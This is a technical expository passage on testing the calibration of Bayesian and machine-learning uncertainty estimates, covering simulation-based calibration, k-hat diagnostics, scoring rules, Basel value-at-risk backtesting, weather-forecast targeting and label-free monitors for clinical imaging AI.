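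The average of five separately trained networks had higher coverage than the typical single network, but could still be overconfident. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, saw the same pattern with a 31-parameter model of a small neural circuit in a crab. They trained five networks on three million simulations. Each network was slightly overconfident, but their average was well calibrated.

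Other researchers design the training to make estimates more cautious. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, develops a method called balancing. One type of network learns to distinguish true pairs of parameters and data from shuffled pairs. Balancing penalises it unless the average probability it gives to "true" on true pairs equals the average probability it gives to "shuffled" on shuffled pairs. In Delaunoy's experiments, balanced methods were often either close to calibrated or underconfident. Delaunoy also replaces the ordinary network with a Bayesian neural network, using a prior designed for this task. This approach needs no penalty and can work with few simulations, which helps when the simulator is slow.

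Hermans and colleagues prefer posteriors that are too wide to ones that are too narrow, because a narrow one can rule out a correct theory, which they consider worse than failing to rule out a wrong one. This argument is good for hypothesis testing but weaker for systems that choose what to do next, because overly wide posteriors also lead to bad choices in Thompson sampling.

### Wrong posteriors that pass

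A method that ignores the data and returns the prior looks the safest. Its coverage is perfect, because 95 per cent of the true values drawn from the prior fall in the prior's 95 per cent region. Its rank histograms are also flat, because the true value and the posterior draws all come from the prior. Many researchers concluded that simulation-based calibration could never detect this failure.

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that testing on simulated data can detect an update that just returns the prior, if testers rank a quantity that depends on the data as well as the parameters. They recommend the likelihood of the simulated dataset. Because the data were generated from the true value, they tend to be more probable under it than under a random draw from the prior. With one measurement, and a variance of 1 for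 both the prior and the measurement noise, the true value gives the higher likelihood in 70 per cent of comparisons. If the draws came from the exact posterior, it would do so in 50 per cent.

In tests on a model with two correlated parameters and three data points, ranking the likelihood took a handful of simulations to detect a program that returned the prior, and about 20 to detect one that skipped only the first data point. With 20 data points, skipping one changed the posterior so little that the discrepancy in the overall likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations. Ranking the likelihood of the skipped point alone detected the error fairly quickly, but a tester would have to suspect that point beforehand.

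The likelihood also detects missing correlations. When Modrák and colleagues gave each parameter its correct separate distribution but treated the two as independent, the parameter histograms stayed flat, while the likelihood, sum, difference and product all revealed the error. Applied work now mentions this limitation. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which tests a model of decisions by language models, states that its flat histograms for single parameters do not show that the joint posterior is correct.

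Errors can also cancel across datasets. If 95 per cent intervals cover the truth 90 per cent of the time for half of all datasets and always for the other half, average coverage is exactly 95 per cent. Modrák and colleagues prove that whenever ranks are uniform but the posterior for the tested quantity is wrong, some subset of the datasets has non-uniform ranks. Splitting the simulations into groups could expose the error, but each group then contains fewer cases, and checking many groups will produce some false alarms.

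### Testing near the data in hand

An analyst with one real dataset cares little about average performance over everything the prior allows. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) therefore focus the test on plausible parameter values by drawing the "true" parameters from the posterior given the real data. They simulate a new dataset from each draw, rerun the inference on the real and simulated data together, and rank the "true" parameters as before.

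The second fit must include the real data as well as the simulated data, or even exact inference will look biased. Suppose the prior for a parameter is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the only real measurement is 2, with a noise variance of 1. The posterior mean is then 1, so a new measurement simulated from the posterior is 1 on average. Fitting the new measurement alone from the original prior gives an average posterior mean of 0.5, while fitting both measurements gives (2 + 1)/3 = 1, which matches the first fit. Cai and colleagues also find that exact inference no longer passes when they recalibrate against draws from the posterior.

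Säilynoja and colleagues give an example of each way the original test can mislead. In a model of 50 groups with five observations each, two equivalent ways of writing the model both led to faulty sampling in a small region of the parameter space. The original test missed the fault even with many repetitions, while the posterior version detected it. For a predator–prey model, the original test flagged problems that disappeared once the analysis included the observed data.

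The posterior version has its own weakness, because its "true" values come from the approximation under test. For the factorised fit to the correlated pair, with a simulated dataset as large as the real one, the intervals for each parameter would cover 91 per cent of these values, compared with 61 per cent in the original test. The fit is already too narrow, so values drawn from it rarely stray far enough to reveal the problem. Ranking the parameters alone would also miss a program that returned the prior both times. The two tests complement each other, and both need to include a quantity that depends on the data.

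Another local method trains a classifier to distinguish draws of the approximate posterior from the true parameters, then evaluates it at the real observation. Deistler and colleagues used 20,000 extra simulations for this test on the crab circuit, and the averaged networks passed. They warn that such tests can mislead when the classifier is poorly trained.

### The cost of repeating the inference

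All the rank and coverage tests repeat the inference, and *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) says this takes substantial computation. If one fit takes an hour, 300 fits take twelve and a half days on a single machine. Hermans and colleagues used 300 repetitions for each method that starts afresh for every dataset, and at least 5,000 test cases for each amortised method. Chance can move the measured coverage of a correct 95 per cent region by about 2.5 percentage points either way with 300 cases, and by about 0.6 with 5,000. Even with fewer repetitions, evaluating a method that starts afresh took about 2,800 days of processor time on average, compared with 200 for an amortised method.

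For an amortised method, the test examines the network that will analyse the real data. Other methods produce a new approximation on each run, so the test examines only the procedure. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend amortised methods for sensitive work. Software has made the testing easier. *GenSBI* (2026), a library for this kind of inference, includes four calibration tests, one of which uses randomly placed regions.

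### The importance-weight diagnostic

Yao and colleagues propose a cheaper check that needs only one fit, to the real data. It rests on the ratio of the exact posterior to the approximation q. The evidence is unknown, but it multiplies every ratio by the same constant and drops out:

1. Draw parameter settings from q, for example 5,000 of them.
2. For each, calculate r = prior × likelihood / q.
3. Take the largest ratios, about 212 of the 5,000, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tail of a distribution.
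4. Report its estimated shape, *k-hat*.

A large k-hat means that a few draws have enormous ratios, so q gives far too little probability to some region that is plausible under the exact posterior. Yao and colleagues consider q close enough to use if k-hat is below 0.5, and imperfect but still useful if it is between 0.5 and 0.7. In both cases, they also recommend smoothing the largest ratios and then weighting the draws by their ratios to correct the remaining error. Above 0.7, they advise improving the fit or switching to Markov chain Monte Carlo.

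That correction matters more than the thresholds suggest. When a normal fit to a single normal parameter has the right centre but is too narrow, the theoretical shape is 1 minus the ratio of the fitted variance to the exact one. A fit with half the exact variance has a shape of 0.5, but its 95 per cent intervals cover only 83 per cent. At 0.7 they cover 72 per cent. With several parameters, the shape depends on the direction in which the fit is narrowest relative to the exact distribution. The factorised fit to the correlated pair has a tenth of the exact variance for the sum, which gives 0.9, a clear warning. The fit with variances of 1 gives 0.47 and passes, although it makes the variance of the difference ten times too large, because excess width keeps the importance ratios small and so hardly affects k-hat.

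*A Targeted Accuracy Diagnostic for Variational Approximations* (2023) makes the general objection that k-hat measures how well q would work as a source of draws for reweighting, not whether it accurately estimates the quantities an analyst wants. Checking one parameter at a time does not solve this, because Yao and colleagues found an example in which fits for single parameters had very small k-hat values but large errors.

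The opposite mismatch appeared in astronomy. Uzsoy, Thorp and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN*, estimated the distances of 157 real supernovae from their changing brightness, using a model with 28 parameters per supernova. Variational inference was about ten times as fast as Markov chain Monte Carlo, and its distances had the same scatter around the expected relation, 0.130 magnitudes. The k-hat values showed no visible relation to the difference between the two methods' distances, and Uzsoy and colleagues judged the diagnostic ineffective for assessing those estimates. K-hat may still have been right about the full posterior, because a fit can misrepresent some of the 28 parameters and still get the distance right.

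*To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) reports similar results for simulated regression problems. K-hat was not clearly linked to prediction error relative to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and higher values went with prediction intervals that were too wide. In the normal examples above, however, high values come from fits that are too narrow. Widening the intervals in response to a high k-hat could therefore make them worse.

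The ratio may be more useful than the shape of its tail. Modrák and colleagues prove that ranking by the ratio of the exact to the approximate posterior density would reveal any error in the posterior, but they call this impractical because it requires the exact density. For a variational fit, though, the density of q is available, and the unknown evidence is the same for every draw on a given dataset, so it does not affect the ranks. A tester could therefore rank by the r in step 2, but would have to refit the model to many simulated datasets.

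## Testing estimates against real outcomes and telling the two errors apart

Simulated data come from the model, so they can expose a faulty update but not an error in the model itself. Finding that kind of error requires real outcomes that the system has not learned from, because a flexible model can match the data it was fitted to and still predict new outcomes badly.

### Scoring predictions

A *scoring rule* gives each prediction a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can do no better, on average, than to report what they believe. Suppose the chance of rain is 70 per cent, and rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, an honest forecaster averages 0.42 and one who always says 100 per cent averages 0.30, so exaggerating lowers the average penalty. Under the *Brier score*, which squares the distance,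 the honest forecaster averages 0.21 and the exaggerator still averages 0.30.

The usual way to compare two forecasters is to average a proper score over the same cases, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. They warn that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose an event happens 98 per cent of the time, and one forecaster always says 99.999 per cent while another always says 85 per cent. The first forecaster has the better Brier score (0.020 against 0.037), but the second has the better log loss (0.20 against 0.23) because log loss severely penalises near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong.

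The choice of rule should therefore depend on the decision. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* describes a method that chooses the best action under the system's beliefs and records its loss once the truth is known. A tester can compare the average of these losses with predictive uncertainty, which is the expected loss under those beliefs. For the sensor whose readings have a variance of 4 and whose model assumes 1, the expected squared error for the next reading is about 1, but the actual squared error averages about 4.

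Intervals should also be scored, because coverage alone favours intervals that are far too wide. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) recommends the *interval score*, which adds the width of the interval to a penalty for misses, so lower scores are better. For a 95 per cent interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the outcome falls outside. The sensor model's interval of ±1.96 has an average score of 17.8, and the correct interval of ±3.92 averages 9.4. An interval of ±10 would contain almost every reading, but its score would be 20.

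### Measuring calibration

An average score depends on both calibration and how predictable the outcomes are. If a model assigns a probability of 80 per cent to events that happen 60 per cent of the time, its Brier score is 0.28. Of this, 0.04 is calibration error (the square of 0.2), which would be zero if the model assigned 60 per cent. The other 0.24 is the variance of the outcomes.

Most models rarely give exactly the same probability twice, so testers group predictions of similar probability into bins. A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency in each bin against the average prediction. The *expected calibration error* is the average size of the gap between the two, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

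*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes two problems with binning. First, opposite errors can cancel within a bin. If events assigned a probability of 62 per cent happen 72 per cent of the time, and equally many events assigned 68 per cent happen 58 per cent of the time, the average prediction and the observed frequency are both 65 per cent, so the bin's gap is zero. Second, small samples create gaps by chance. If a model correctly assigns a probability of 50 per cent to 20 cases, the observed frequency will still differ from 50 per cent by about 9 points on average. These chance gaps do not cancel between bins, because the calculation ignores their sign.

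Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times. With 200 images and the usual 15 bins, the measured calibration error was consistently large, though the true error was zero. This bias also affected the choice of method for correcting a network's probabilities. When they compared three such methods on ten real networks, the standard measure picked the best one for only three networks. Their alternative measure picked the best one for seven. It puts equal numbers of cases in each bin and adds bins for as long as the observed frequencies keep rising from bin to bin.

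*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states that for any estimator and any sample size, some data-generating process makes the average estimate badly wrong, so no method can solve this problem completely. The difficulty arises when the true frequency varies sharply between almost identical predictions. The paper's measure sorts the cases by predicted probability, multiplies each case's error by its neighbour's, and averages the products. In a calibrated model, neighbouring errors are unrelated and the products average zero. In the 80 per cent example they average 0.04. On average, the measure never exceeds the true squared error, and for smoothly varying errors the shortfall shrinks in proportion to the sample size.

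In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead fit a correction to some of the cases and measure how much it improves the score on the others. An imperfect correction removes only part of the error, so the estimate is a lower bound on average. Unlike a binned error of the same size, a value clearly above zero is therefore good evidence of miscalibration.

Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 31,951 hospital stays. Using each patient's highest score before sepsis as the prediction gave an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5 per cent of alerts were correct. Counting every score separately gave an AUC of 0.62, and 4 per cent of alerts were correct. Staff see the scores as they arrive and don't know which will be the highest, so the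 lower figures are closer to their experience.

### Coverage and the number of cases it takes

Overall coverage can hide failures in particular groups or periods, but tests on small groups are weak. Suppose a tester checks 95 per cent intervals on a group of 40 patients and flags the model if five or more outcomes fall outside their intervals. The test will flag a correct model about 5 per cent of the time. A model that misses twice as often as it should will go undetected 63 per cent of the time. With 200 patients and a threshold of 16 misses, that falls to about 14 per cent. Checking many groups also produces about one false alarm for every 20 groups if the model is correct.

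Bank regulation has a well-documented example of this trade-off. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banking supervision, requires banks to compare each day's loss with their model's 99 per cent value-at-risk for that day. A day when the loss is larger is called an *exception*. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sorts the results into three zones by number of exceptions. Zero to four exceptions fall in the green zone, which has no consequences. Five to nine fall in the amber zone, where the multiplier used to set the bank's required capital rises from 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.92. Ten or more fall in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to 2 and the bank may lose permission to use the model. The table gives the probability of each zone, calculated from the figures in the Basel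 Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Real coverage of the model | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with 98 per cent coverage has twice the permitted rate of exceptions but still lands in the green zone about 44 per cent of the time. If losses follow a normal distribution, such a model understates the 99 per cent loss by about 12 per cent. Starting the amber zone at three exceptions would let only 12 per cent of these models through, but it would also flag 46 per cent of accurate ones. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), which calls the middle zone yellow, acknowledges that no single cut-off avoids both errors.

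More data would help. Over 1,000 days, a cut-off of 15 exceptions would flag about 8 per cent of accurate models and miss about 10 per cent of those with 98 per cent coverage. But 1,000 days is four years of trading, during which the portfolio, the markets and probably the model would change.

Longer horizons make the shortage worse. A year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, so an accurate 99 per cent model would have no exceptions in 78 per cent of years, and a model with only 98 per cent coverage would have none in 60 per cent. The Basel Committee avoids ten-day tests because banks change their positions within ten days, so the actual result no longer comes from the portfolio that the model assessed.

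The probabilities in the table assume that exceptions are independent. Four exceptions in one week would count as green, although such a cluster suggests that the model reacts too slowly to market turmoil. The test also ignores the size of each excess loss. It helps to look at when the misses occurred as well, as was possible with the record of the COVID-19 forecasts.

The Basel rules also test each trading desk, which is a way of checking coverage by subgroup. A desk can no longer use its model after more than 12 exceptions at the 99 per cent level or 30 at the 97.5 per cent level. The limit of 12 is lenient, since a desk whose model covers only 95 per cent of outcomes at the 99 per cent level would stay within it 52 per cent of the time. But a bank with 50 desks and accurate models would expect about five false alarms a year if it raised an alarm at five exceptions per desk.

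### Checking a fitted model against the data

A *posterior predictive check* needs no new data. The analyst draws parameter settings from the posterior, simulates a dataset from each, and compares the simulated datasets with the real one on a chosen feature. For 100 sensor readings, nearly all the simulated datasets would have a variance between about 0.7 and 1.3, while the real readings would have a variance near 4, so the check would clearly show that the model's variance is wrong.

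The result depends on the feature the analyst chooses. A check on the average reading would pass, because fitting has already adjusted the model's mean to match the data. The check can also find errors only where there are data. For example, the straight line fitted to measurements at the two ends of a curve would pass, and only held-out readings spread over the whole range would reveal the curve.

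### Predicted against realised reduction

The most direct way to test a system's estimate of how much new data will reduce its uncertainty is to collect the data. The tester records the predicted reduction, updates the system by its real method, and compares the measured reduction with the prediction.

The test needs an average over many comparable cases, because a single outcome can differ widely from the prediction. For the coin that landed heads nine times in ten, another toss is predicted to reduce uncertainty by 0.0008, but uncertainty actually falls by 0.009 after heads or rises by 0.039 after tails. *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain* (2025) shows the same effect for repeated noisy measurements of one number. An unlucky run of measurements can temporarily undo earlier progress, so that the system appears to have gained more information than it has.

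A model's uncertainty and its error can fall by different amounts. The sensor model predicts exactly how much its variance will fall, but its actual squared error falls by four times as much. The test should therefore also record how much the score on held-out outcomes improved.

The choice of cases can also bias the comparison. If the system acquires only the data with the highest predicted value, the winner's curse makes realised gains fall short of predictions even when the estimates are right on average. Acquiring a few randomly chosen items as well shows how much of the shortfall comes from selection.

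Weather forecasting offers a rare published example. In winter, US aircraft drop instruments over the Pacific to improve storm forecasts. The ensemble transform Kalman filter predicts how much each possible flight would reduce the variance of the forecast error. In *Can We Predict the Reduction in Forecast Error Variance*, Majumdar, Bishop and colleagues checked the filter's predictions for 12 flight days in early 2000. Forecasters had run the national model with and without the new observations, so the change in each forecast, which the paper calls the signal, was known.

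If the filter's assumptions were right, the variance of the signal would equal the reduction in error variance. When 242 drop locations were sorted into three groups by predicted signal, the groups with larger predictions had larger real signals, but the predictions were about 8 times too large at the time the observations entered the model. In a similar test on 30 forecast regions, the predictions were about 14 times too large at the time being forecast. Larger signals also went with larger reductions in forecast error, though not in proportion.

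The predictions would therefore help a planner choose between flights but would badly overstate each flight's benefit relative to its cost. To correct this, the researchers proposed dividing future predictions by 14, a factor that barely changed when they left out any one region. They think the filter overstates errors in the starting conditions, and they note that its assumptions about those errors differ greatly from those of the national model. The gap looks largely like an update error, because the calculation assumed a different way of taking in data from the one the forecasters used.

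The confidence limits are probably too narrow, because the study treats nearby locations as independent. It also measures forecast error against the forecasting centre's own later estimate of the weather, which has errors too.

Sellwood, Majumdar and Hodyss, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the E.T.K.F. Targeting Method*, repeated the comparison for 2006, following forecasts for up to six days. They found a clear relationship between the predicted and real signals when the observations entered the model, none between 24 and 72 hours, and a strong one from 96 hours onwards. They suggest noise hid the relationship at 24 to 72 hours. But they chose the test regions by looking at maps of both signals, which could have created some of the agreement at longer horizons. They had not yet tested whether the signals were associated with smaller errors.

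Published checks like these seem to be rare for practical reasons. Most work on choosing data reports the accuracy of the final model, which is what users care about and requires no record of each prediction. The direct check also requires acquiring data many times and measuring the system before and after each acquisition. Forecasting centres can rerun a forecast without the new data, but a laboratory that trains a network once on each batch gets only one noisy comparison per batch.

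### A procedure for attribution

Simulated and real tests together can locate an error that neither could locate alone:

1. Test the update on simulated data, including quantities that depend on the data as well as the parameters.
2. If the update fails, measure the error and correct it before judging the model. The proxy may be wrong as well.
3. If the update passes but real outcomes disagree with the estimates, suspect the proxy. Posterior predictive checks can show which feature of the data the model gets wrong, a comparison of old and recent records can reveal change over time, and an audit can reveal bad labels.
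4. If both tests pass, repeat them at longer horizons and for subgroups, because errors can cancel.

The table applies this to examples from earlier sections, with the coverage of 95 per cent intervals where it applies.

| Example | Simulated data | Real outcomes | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor model with the wrong variance | Pass (95%) | Fail (67%) | Proxy error |
| Factorised fit, sum of two correlated parameters | Fail (46%) | Fail (46%) | Update error |
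| Factorised fit, difference of the parameters, with noisier data than the model assumes | Fail (99%) | Pass (95%) | Errors that offset each other |
| Coin learner with a fixed step size, one toss ahead | Pass | Pass | Unknown until tested further ahead |

The sensor is the clearest case. Its uncertainty estimates pass every simulated test, and even a perfect update would not correct them. A few dozen real readings would be enough to reveal the problem, because about a third of them would fall outside the 95 per cent intervals.

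The third example shows why a fit that passes a test on real outcomes still needs other checks. Someone who saw only the 95 per cent coverage would trust the fit, but also testing the sum of the parameters would reveal the problem.

Testing the fixed-step learner over a longer horizon reveals an error that a one-toss test misses. After one toss, its predicted reduction in uncertainty agrees with the average realised reduction for coins that match its beliefs. Over 100 tosses, the predicted reduction is 0.062, but the realised reduction averages about 0.016.

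An approximate updating method that passes step 1 can still fail on real data that differ from the simulated data. This is a particular risk for networks trained only on simulations. Rerunning a few real cases with a slow but trusted method, such as a long Markov chain Monte Carlo run, shows whether the approximation fails on them. If the fast and slow methods agree but real outcomes disagree with both, the error comes from the proxy. The sizes of the two errors still depend on the order in which an analyst corrects them.

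Banks have to separate the two errors in a similar way. In the Basel Committee's profit and loss attribution test, a trading desk runs the same day's real market movements through both its risk model and its more detailed pricing system, then compares the results for the same positions. Since both use real movements, any difference comes from simplifications in the risk model rather than a poor market forecast. A correlation below 0.7 disqualifies the desk's model. This test would probably have missed JPMorgan's spreadsheet error, because that error distorted the estimated volatility and not the value of the positions. Counting exceptions could have caught it.

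### What limits testing after deployment

**Late and missing labels.** Suppose a model correctly predicts that 20 per cent of machines will fail within a year, and 10 per cent have failed after six months. Counting the machines still running as if they had survived the year makes the model seem to predict twice as many failures as it should, while scoring only the machines whose outcome is known gives a failure rate of 100 per cent. The tester should compare the failures so far with the probability the model gave for six months. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) examines which scoring rules remain proper when testing ends before every event has happened. Labels that never arrive are harder to handle, especially if people check only the cases a system flags, because the cases it missed then stay unknown.

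Alerts can change the outcomes used to test a model. Suppose patients who trigger an alert have a 30 per cent chance of deteriorating without prompt treatment, and prompt treatment prevents half of these cases. Only 15 per cent will then deteriorate, and a correct model will appear to predict twice the true risk. If the hospital retrains the model on those records, it will lower its scores for these patients and may stop triggering the alerts that protected them. Running the model before launch without showing staff its alerts gives outcomes that the alerts haven't affected, but only for that period. Withholding some alerts at random after launch would keep the test valid, but could harm the patients whose alerts are withheld.

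A test over a long window is slow to detect drift. If a bank's rate of exceptions doubles from 1 to 2 per cent, the expected count over the last 250 days is still 3.75 six months later, which is inside the green zone. A shorter window reacts faster but contains fewer exceptions, so the test is weaker.

A system's past accuracy doesn't show how well it will do on a kind of input it has never processed. A detector can flag inputs that look unusual, but someone has to check the outcomes to find out whether the system handles them well.

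### Monitors that need no labels

Some monitors estimate how far to trust each prediction without waiting for outcomes. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes one for commercial software that checks scans for brain bleeds. Hospitals usually cannot inspect such software, so the researchers trained five networks of different designs on the same task. The radiologist can use the share of networks that agree with the software, from none to all five, to decide whether to trust the result or look again.

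In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, when the software reported a bleed, warnings about low agreement improved accuracy by more than enough to justify the false alarms, however common bleeds were. When it reported no bleed, the benefit depended on how common bleeds were. Suppose, for example, that the software catches 90 per cent of bleeds and correctly clears 95 per cent of healthy scans, and that the monitor flags 60 per cent of the missed bleeds and 10 per cent of the correct all-clears. If 30 per cent of patients have bleeds, radiologists will recheck about four correct results for each missed bleed they find. If 2 per cent do, radiologists will recheck about 78 for each one they find.

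The signal is an uncertainty estimate with the same weaknesses as other ensembles. Networks with different designs should make less similar errors than copies of one design, but the monitor's mistakes were mostly on extremely subtle bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed. These also mislead radiologists, so the monitor is least useful in the cases where people most need help. Its performance also differed by gender, age and race, which Fang and colleagues attribute to gaps in the training data or differences between the training and test populations.

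A monitor can calculate the disagreement between models and their average uncertainty without labels, because both depend only on predictions. Without labels, it cannot calculate the discrepancy between a model and reality, which Alamri and colleagues call grounding. If all five networks and the software have learned the same mistake, they agree completely and the monitor reports high confidence.

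Training the monitor still requires labelled scans for each task, but performance levelled off after about a quarter of the training data, so fewer scans are needed. Four or five networks worked best.

Monitoring agreement among the networks helps a hospital decide which scans deserve a second look, and a sudden fall in average agreement is a good reason to investigate. But it cannot measure the software's error rate. For that, the hospital needs experts to check a random sample that includes cases where every network agreed, because reviewing only the flagged scans would miss the errors that all the networks share.
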